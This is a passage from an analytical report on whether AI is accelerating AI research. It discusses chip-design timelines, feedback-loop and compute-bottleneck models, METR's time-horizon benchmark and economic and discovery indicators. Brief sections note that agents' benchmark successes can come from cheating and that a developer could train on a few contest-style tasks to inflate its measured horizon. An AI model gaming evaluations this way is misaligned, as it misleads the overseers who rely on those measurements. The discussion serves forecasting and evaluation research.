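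A chip may be more powerful just because it is bigger and more expensive, rather than better designed. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold.

Performance per dollar can mislead as well. It rises when buyers switch from Nvidia chips to ones designed by Google or Amazon, because Epoch AI counts those at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, without a margin like Nvidia's. It also rises unevenly. It improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Blackwell chips were already on sale by late 2024, so Nvidia's engineers had finished designing them before today's coding agents existed. The jump is therefore not evidence that those agents sped up chip design.

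Comparing successive chips made on the same manufacturing process helps isolate the effect of design. Google's TPU v7 and TPU v8 allow this comparison because both use TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes. If the newer chip does more work per square millimetre of silicon with the same amount of memory and electricity, better design is probably the main reason, although different versions of the process and faster memory could explain some of the gain.

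The comparison should also measure performance on real AI work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. OpenAI built Jalapeño to move less data so that the chip would run closer to its theoretical peak speed. A comparison of peak speeds would miss that improvement.

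None of this shows that AI did the design work. To determine that, the observer needs the company's records of who did which work and how long it took, and ideally a similar project that used less AI for comparison.

### Code for chips that already exist

AI can also get more computing out of chips that are already running. When AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini, Google didn't have to manufacture anything. A company can test and deploy new code within days, so these improvements belong to the software loop, even though engineers often discuss them together with hardware.

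Better code adds computing power much sooner than a better chip design does. Suppose a company's AI finds code that makes all its chips 10% faster, and on the same day its engineers tape out a chip that is 10% better than the current one. The code adds 10% to the company's computing power almost at once, while the new chip adds nothing for 15 months. If the company then buys only the new chip, and its purchases of computing grow 2.5-fold a year, the new chips will make up about 60% of its computing power after another year. The better design will then have added about 6%, 27 months after tape-out.

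Software already seems to account for most of the gains in efficiency. According to the IEA's earlier report, software and hardware improvements together have been cutting the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. If the hardware's energy efficiency improved about as fast as its performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year, software would have to account for the remaining factor of nearly seven. Part of that comes from smaller models doing tasks that once required large ones.

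The same AI agent can work on both code and circuits, so a headline about AI "improving chips" may refer to either. The difference matters because a circuit improvement, unlike a code improvement, takes effect only after a factory makes the new chip.

### Is chip design a useful early warning?

The main objection to this route to more computing power is that it is slow. If a company begins a chip today, in December 2026, with the best available AI and matches OpenAI's nine months, it will tape out in September 2027 and have the chip in a data centre around December 2028. Those two years are longer than the six to eighteen months that Cotra thinks there may be to act on a warning. The software loop could run through several generations of models before the first of these chips was in use.

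Chips in use today therefore provide little evidence about today's AI, because their designers worked with models from 2025 or earlier. Spending, factory capacity and memory have also affected the supply of computing far more than any design tool has, so a change in one of them could easily hide an acceleration in design or create the appearance of one.

The argument in favour is that chips are physical. A company can easily inflate a count of agent-workdays, but the masks for a tape-out on a leading process cost tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders can buy or rent many of the finished chips and measure them. TSMC's records could confirm when each design arrived, so nobody would have to trust the AI company. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI data centres by satellite and estimates that their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026.

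Chip design is a poor first warning, but it may be one of the better guides to how long an acceleration that started in software could continue, which forecasters can't learn from software measures. If a shortage of computing for experiments holds back the software loop, how long rapid progress lasts will depend on how quickly better chips arrive.

Monitoring should also begin before chips are finished. A company knows how long a design took, from first specification to tape-out, more than a year before the chip enters a data centre. It could report this time for every chip without revealing anything about the design.

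Several milestones would be much stronger evidence than another announcement that AI helped with a chip:

1. **Two successive generations arrive sooner than the ones before, with no loss of improvement.** The second condition matters because a company can always release smaller updates more often. Chips that double in performance every 24 months improve exactly as fast as chips that become 1.41 times as good every 12.
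2. **A company tapes out many more designs with the same number of engineers.** Since overlapping teams can keep the release schedule fixed, cheaper design may first appear as a wider range of chips.
3. **Performance per wafer starts rising faster on an unchanged process.** Bigger budgets and new factories couldn't explain this.
4. **Performance per dollar improves by well over 66% a year for more than one generation.** That is the top of Epoch AI's interval for the recent trend. The Blackwell spurt was faster while it lasted, so a single generation isn't enough.
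5. **The 15 months after tape-out shrink substantially.** Better design software could do little to cause this. It would suggest that AI had begun to speed up factories and construction, and the chip-production loop would then need watching much more closely than chip design.

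## What a measured acceleration says about what comes next

If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, the pace could keep rising, hold steady or fall back. The scores so far are compatible with all three. Better AI does research faster, but improvements get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### Returns to research

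A simple model shows when each effect is stronger. Let S be the level of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Suppose S equals the total amount of research ever done, raised to the power r. Doubling that total doubles S if r = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.62 if r = 0.7.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so they do twice as much research a month. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, and AI does that research twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

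2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the last one.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59× | 0.79× | 2.2 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69× | 1.35× | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two and a half years. Real software would reach some limit first, but the model doesn't include one.

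r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is to begin with. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all of AI R&D, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Even with r at 0.7, the first year or two after that could bring far more progress than any year before it.

### Which side of 1?

If research effort has grown at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume efficiency has tripled each year. They assume effort has also tripled each year, because staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. That gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is on the dividing line.

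Other estimates of efficiency lead to very different answers, even if effort triples in every case.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, older estimate) | 1.0 |
| 4-fold (Forethought) | 1.3 |
| 10-fold (whole training process) | 2.1 |

Forethought's six-month doubling time is the midpoint between two estimates. The eight-month doubling time for training efficiency leaves out improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every four months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Using the six-month figure, Forethought concluded that r is probably above 1.

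The tenfold estimate is the broadest, but its interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which puts r between 0.6 and 3.6. It also includes gains from better training data, which AI companies spend heavily on. If that spending grew more than threefold a year, effort grew faster than the table assumes and r is lower. The evidence slightly supports r being above 1, but not enough to be confident of it.

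A measured acceleration does little to show how returns to research are changing, because research effort has accelerated as well. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose a company spent an average of a tenth of its research budget on such agents over six months, while the agents' compute grew 100-fold and all other research inputs grew at their usual rate of threefold a year. Total effort would then grow 2.6-fold in those six months instead of 1.7-fold, or about 1.7 times as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale. Progress would have to be about 1.7 times as fast as usual just to show that returns had not got worse.

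Growth from giving agents a larger share of research compute is also limited, because a company that has raised that share from 0.2% to 20% can raise it at most fivefold more. Extrapolating Anthropic's acceleration therefore requires knowing how much of it came from better agents and how much from giving them more compute.

### A loop at half strength

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so today's feedback is weaker than you would expect from r alone. Suppose hiring and new chips alone would raise effective compute by 1%. That makes AI slightly better, so it gets more research done, which adds another 0.5%. This in turn adds 0.25%, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2%, so progress settles at twice its old pace.

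In general, if each gain leads to a further gain g times as large, the pace settles at 1 / (1 − g) times the old one. A g of 0.75 gives four times the old pace and 0.9 gives ten times. At exactly 1, progress would continue at a steady rate even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips. Above 1, it would keep accelerating even then, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. In the simple model, where AI does everything, g equals r.

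So Anthropic could have doubled its pace with a loop strength of 0.5, where 1 is self-sustaining. That is only partly reassuring, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 would double the pace again. The calculation also gives the pace after it settles, which may differ from the pace in a single year. A sudden jump in uplift produces a burst of progress that fades as the easy ideas run out, so even a loop well below 0.5 could produce one fast year.

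Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

1. **The return to research, r.** They use 1.
2. **How much capabilities improve when methods do.** Each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points to the ECI, Epoch AI's capabilities index.
3. **How much more research gets done for each extra ECI point.** This is by far the least certain number.

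If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of g starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Even if the self-reported uplift of 4 from the spring of 2026 were accurate, that would be only 9% per point, which makes g about 0.56. But labour is only part of research effort. If it counts for half, g falls to 0.28 and the pace settles at 1.4 times the old one.

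Anthropic's later polls don't clearly support Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop has been getting stronger. Self-reported uplift doubled from about 6 to about 12 between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. If four months separated the two models, and models were gaining about 26 points a year on Anthropic's index, uplift doubled over roughly 9 points, or grew about 8% per point. The two indices are not quite comparable and the polls are poor evidence, but this growth rate is weaker evidence of a runaway loop than an uplift of 12 might suggest.

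In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The compute bottleneck

AI can increase a company's research labour much faster than the company can add chips. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

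If the pace of progress rises as a power of labour, the interviewees' guesses imply powers between 0.10 and 0.44. Cotra's estimate, that about 10 times the labour doubles the pace, implies 0.30. At that power, 900 times the labour would speed up progress only about eightfold. The guesses come from just five people, whom the interviewers knew professionally and who probably lean towards expecting fast progress.

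In the simple model, a fixed supply of experiment compute can make each doubling of S take longer than the last, instead of less time. Suppose that compute counts for as much as labour. Doubling the AI labour then produces only √2 = 1.41 times as much research. At r = 1.3, the next doubling of S needs 1.70 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.70 / 1.41 = 1.2 times as long, compared with 0.85 times as long without the bottleneck. For doublings to get shorter despite the bottleneck, r would have to be above 2.

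The best reply is that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If S doubles, a company can train a test model of a given ability with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the original formula applies again. But this reply holds only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers have to test each idea on a model nearly as large as the next release, better methods don't free up any chips.

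*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates how easily labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their formula. Labour replaces compute easily in one version but hardly at all in the other, which allows for the growing size of the leading models. Four companies over about ten years provide too little data to choose between them.

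The interviews don't settle the question either. One researcher pointed out that some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, although it works on GPT-4. But companies already do most of their exploring with small experiments, and the time needed to write the code often limits these.

AI could also get more out of each experiment by catching subtle bugs, stopping runs that are clearly failing, and choosing better experiments. One interviewee suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices would help enormously. Another thought that people already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much they could improve. Some useful work, such as fine-tuning models for special purposes, needs relatively little compute.

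Moving chips from training to experiments would help much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, so cancelling every final run would have given researchers only about a ninth more compute for experiments.

Training time is another limit, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Forethought responds that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With methods ten times as efficient, it could train an equally good model in nine days instead of three months, a much better one in the original three months, or something in between. Shorter runs produce less capable models than longer runs with the same methods, so this limit slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it.

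Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap survey from which companies could learn a lot about the compute bottleneck. Companies would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If doubling the researchers would add almost nothing, faster AI researchers will soon add little as well.

### Other things that could weaken or strengthen the loop

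Data may matter more than chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Filtering out bad text probably gives a one-time gain. AI might help produce a continuing supply of good practice tasks for reinforcement learning, but companies are only beginning to learn how to build them.

The loop could also be strong and still not transform much. It depends on AI being good at improving AI, which is largely work with quick, checkable results. AI could become superb at this, and at mathematics and programming, while improving much more slowly at work where success is harder to score. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But it might not stay narrow, since a system that is good at improving AI could discover how to make models learn new kinds of work from far fewer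 examples.

Revenue and investment have the opposite effect. Better AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. This adds to the software loop, so the combined feedback could sustain itself even if g for software alone stayed below 1. This route is slower because chips take time to make and install, and local opposition can delay it further. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

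METR looked for most of these limits at Anthropic. It considered algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of strong diminishing returns or of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, so it is not confident in its current answer. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

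If no bottleneck appears for a year, Anthropic can probably keep improving its models at about the present pace. For the pace to rise, the feedback loop also has to get stronger, or companies have to add people and chips faster than before.

### Four forecasts and how to test them

In the subtitle of her article, Cotra writes that a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year, though this is not necessarily her forecast. A simple version of the compounding shows how that could happen. Progress now runs at twice the old pace, so what used to take a year takes six months. If the pace doubles again each time Anthropic completes another year's worth of progress at the old pace, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and any number of them fit into twelve months. If each doubling instead takes two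 years' worth of progress, the series lasts 24 months.

Observers can soon test the extrapolation. It predicts that by the middle of 2027, Anthropic's models will be improving by more than 50 points a year on its index, about four times the old rate. With the scatter assumed in the earlier worked example, a change that large would stand out after about six months. A steady 26 points a year would be a remarkable pace but would still count against the extrapolation. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. If the company repeats that analysis regularly, outsiders won't have to wait for each model's release to check its pace.

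METR is more cautious. It sees a significant risk of further acceleration but does not predict it. A slowdown before November 2027 would count against METR's view if Anthropic's records showed that the cause was one of the four limits METR examined, such as a growing queue of experiments waiting for chips. The view would gain support if the pace held and more of the gains came from AI working alone. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that such work will soon matter more.

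Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. That puts g between 0.1 and 0.2. The formula used by Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar range if labour counts for half of research effort and the uplift from Opus 4.8 was between 1.6 and 2.5 instead of 4.

Naam mainly argues that enormous increases in AI activity lead to smaller increases at each step towards a result. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens, its engineers produced about seven times as much code, and each researcher ran 1.6 times as many experiments. If those numbers described a fixed relationship, experiments would rise only as the 0.1 power of tokens. But they probably make the feedback loop look weaker than it is, because token use started from a low level and chips are scarce, so AI may improve experiments without greatly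 increasing their number.

Naam's estimate also conflicts with METR's. With g between 0.1 and 0.2, the pace should settle at 1.1 to 1.25 times the old one, which is below METR's range. If Naam is right about the loop, much of Anthropic's acceleration must be temporary or have causes other than AI, and the pace should fall back.

Naam's strongest evidence for now concerns what AI agents can do without human help. Averaged over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam reports that this time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. An AI system that builds its own successor will seem distant if the horizon is still under an hour or two in late 2027, but a horizon of several days by then would seriously weaken Naam's case.

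METR's expenditure horizon offers a second test of diminishing returns. According to The Decoder, people who improved the NanoGPT record spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Agents should be able to test such ideas cheaply, but so far they have gained at most about 1.5% before stalling. If Naam is right, newer models will stall too, perhaps a little later. If agents keep making progress as their budget grows from $10,000 to $100,000, that would be evidence against his view.

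In a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Even so, 20% is a substantial chance for such a drastic change within about two years. In August 2025, experts in a METR pilot study gave the same 20% to a much milder event, a tripling in the growth rate of effective compute by 2029.

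Erdil's median would look more plausible if progress stayed fast in mathematics and code but AI still needed people for messier work. A widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can score and on tasks only an experienced person can judge would be a sign of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil on how a lack of good data could hold capabilities back. The main evidence against Erdil's median would be AI starting to do whole categories of research without human involvement. Claude did none of Anthropic's R&D work at that level in August 2026.

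Another year at the present pace would count against both Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's weak loop. It would leave the most important question open, though, because it would fit METR's finding and Erdil's median equally well. To tell those two apart, an observer would need to measure research effort as carefully as capabilities and see whether g was still near 0.5 or had begun to climb.

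## How these warnings compare with other indicators

METR's estimate took four researchers 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and outsiders have to take most of the evidence on trust. Other indicators of transformative AI take much less work to follow. A good indicator would change early, rarely mislead, be hard to game and be visible from outside the companies, but every candidate lacks at least one of these qualities.

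| Indicator | How early it moves | How often it misleads | How easily companies can game it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI R&D inside companies | Very early | Often, if it measures activity or opinion | Easily, unless outsiders check the records | The company and reviewers it invites |
| Speed of chip design | Early for design times, late for chips in use | Often, since money and good staff also save time | Easily for announcements, hardly for finished chips | The design team first, then customers |
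| METR's time horizon | Fairly early, once a model is public | Fairly often, especially for the newest models | With some effort, by training for similar tasks | Anyone |
| Public discoveries | Very early in some fields, late in others | Often, since more searching also finds more | Hard to fake, easy to hide | Anyone |
| Spending on compute | Before the models it pays for | Often, since it reflects hopes | Hardly, since it costs real money | Investors, each quarter |
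| AI company revenue | After customers find a model useful | Fairly often | Hardly, once auditors check the accounts | Investors, each quarter |
| Long-term real interest rates | Early, if investors see the change coming | Very often | Hardly at all | Anyone, every day |
| Expert forecasts | Early, if the experts are right | Often | Indirectly, through the data companies release | Anyone |
| Productivity and economic growth | Last | Often over a year, seldom over a decade | Hardly at all | Anyone, after revisions |

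Most of the earliest evidence is private, and most public evidence appears late. Interest rates and forecasts are public and forward-looking, but they reflect only what investors and experts already believe.

### METR's time horizon

AI companies compete for the highest time horizon, and investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The number is often misread as how long an agent can keep working. It is really the difficulty of a task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

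1. **Time people.** METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. **Test the model.** An agent tries each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then look for successes that came from cheating.
3. **Fit a curve.** If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks.

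In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5.2 reached about six hours a year later. This ninefold rise was harder to achieve than the tenfold rise before it, although the two look alike on the chart. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise quickly through that range without the model getting much better. Longer tasks do get steadily harder for AI, so the ninefold rise is better evidence of fast progress, and it took little more than half as long.

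The newest models are the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. In March it had about 230 tasks in 80 families (METR, 2026). The version of the test released in January had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Running an agent on the same tasks more times doesn't narrow the interval much, because an agent often passes a given task every time or never. Since adding Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Adding longer tasks is a lot of work, since timing three people on one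 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled labor.

There are so few long tasks that a handful can decide a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours but had a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six samples in the two-to-four-hour range. Those samples came mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a company that trained a model for such contests could have raised its horizon considerably without improving it at anything else. METR keeps tasks private, which makes this harder but not impossible.

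Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's tasks contrived and says that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-day job, but they matter less for detecting an acceleration. If METR's testers are always twice as slow as real experts, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected.

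METR has begun to address both the shortage of long tasks and the tidiness of the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, so the original chart probably exaggerates how close AI is to doing research by itself.

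### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the time horizon greatly overstates the length of tasks AI agents can complete in real work, and that the overstatement grows every month. Agents complete tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI with 80% success. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

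Some of this gap is expected because METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times as fast. Accounting for this difference could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

The choice of 80% matters as well. OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks both rose steeply between March and October 2026. A curve of METR's type that passes through each month's two figures gives these horizons:

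| OpenAI's internal tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's chart. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, so the curve became flatter (β fell from 1.0 to 0.66). Agents may fail at short tasks for reasons a better model can't fix, such as a vague request or a broken tool.

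These horizons are rough, because two points are the minimum for such a curve, the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data, and a change in the kinds of task that researchers delegated has probably inflated the growth. The horizons still weaken the claim that real work is falling ever further behind. Naam is right that nobody should leave an agent alone with a day's research and expect a usable result. But the 50% horizon may be the better guide to whether AI speeds up research, because a researcher who can check results quickly gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time.

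### Revenue, spending, growth and interest rates

Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think of AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while people who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to those who work in the industry. The two sides can therefore each find support for their existing views in the same year's events.

Revenue is the market indicator closest to AI capabilities, since customers pay for what they find useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Some of this apparent acceleration may reflect a change in the mix of companies. Todd notes that Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, had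 become a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year.

This kind of shift can produce an acceleration by itself. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Revenue also doesn't reflect models that a company uses internally but hasn't yet put on sale, which are the models that would drive a software loop.

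Spending on compute is an earlier indicator, because companies order chips and power long before they have the models. It reflects what executives expect, and they could be wrong. It is also a rival explanation for faster progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as an explanation. More staff, more data and more compute for experiments would all appear as spending, so anyone who sees capabilities improve faster should check whether spending started growing faster first.

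Economic growth and productivity measure the transformation itself, so they change last. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). This is strong evidence that AI had not yet transformed the American economy, but almost no evidence about whether it soon would. Suppose a group of workers earns 5% of all pay, and AI makes them 30% more productive over three years. National output per hour would rise by about 1.5% in total, or half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations.

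Real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) could in principle move years earlier. In the standard economic model, the real rate is

r = ρ + θg

where g is expected growth, ρ is how impatient people are, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save, so a rise would not reveal which of the two investors had in mind.

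A small chance of transformative AI is hard to detect in interest rates. If investors give a 10% chance to 20% growth and otherwise expect 2%, expected growth is 3.8% and the real rate rises by about 1.8 percentage points. American long-term real rates moved by more than that in 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Bond traders also have no special knowledge of what is happening inside AI companies. Stable rates are therefore only weak evidence that transformative AI is not coming, though a very large, lasting rise that nobody could explain by inflation, government borrowing or monetary policy would be strong evidence that it is.

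### Public discoveries

If AI speeds up research in general, the world should be making more discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in every public record that METR's staff and their AI agents could find. As of August, the results varied greatly by field.

**Reports of security flaws rose sharply in 2026.** cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had 9 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from 6 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Microsoft's count was about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, though only 1.3% of its entries credit AI. Part of the rise may come from people looking harder, since Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws.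 The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly.

**Mathematical research probably sped up.** Researchers posted 377 new combinatorics papers in January and 743 in July. More papers may not mean more discoveries, so METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and counted three that AI had helped to solve during 2026. It called this weak evidence of an acceleration, because most of the lists are short and mathematicians solve few of the problems in any year.

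METR followed seven records of algorithmic progress, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the NanoGPT speedrun and the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of them, but none had clearly begun to improve faster.

The flat trend in algorithms, the field closest to AI R&D, is less reassuring than it seems, because AI companies have a strong reason to keep better training methods secret. They have no such reason to hide a flaw in cURL. They also restrict what outsiders can do with their models. Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5 to be less effective at work on frontier language models, so someone trying to break a public record for training speed may have had weaker help than Anthropic's own staff.

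The mathematics record changed substantially within three months. According to The Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, OpenAI released nine papers on 24 November, along with computer-checkable versions of some of their results. The papers report an answer to Smale's ninth problem, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. The day before, Anthropic had published a 70-page paper by Claude on Valiant's conjecture, a question about the limits of computation that dates from 1979. The paper came with a proof in about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A sixteen-year-old working with GPT-6.2 Astra had a catalogue of 168 results, 87 of which Lean had verified.

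An indicator can stay nearly flat and give no sign of a coming advance, as happened with the matrix multiplication exponent. All the improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, and then OpenAI reported its exact value in a paper. This result does not make training models faster, though. Earlier record-setting methods saved work only on matrices far too large for any real computer.

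A surge of discoveries also doesn't prove that models have suddenly improved. An internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős, but The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* pointed out that a mathematician had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale to the public, to reproduce the result. The discovery may have come when it did because OpenAI searched many problems at once. To tell whether better models or more searching caused a surge, researchers would have to give older models the same problems and budget.

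### How forecasters weigh the signs

Forecasters can combine all this evidence, including evidence that is hard to quantify. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks the same group of experts questions about AI. If the average forecast changes, the experts have changed their minds, whereas a change between separate surveys may only mean that different people answered. But panel members can react only to what they know, and most of them work outside the leading companies.

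The AI Futures Project publishes more of its reasoning than most forecasters, so its revisions show which signs influenced its forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by the spring its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep even if doing so meant laying off all its human software engineers.

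At first the group estimated that date from METR's time horizon. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method very weak in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, because it is clearer how much uplift would amount to full automation.

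The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Anthropic's spring poll, in which staff judged their own productivity, gave an uplift of 4. If their judgment was accurate, uplift minus 1 starts at 3 and the forecast moves eight months earlier, to September 2027.

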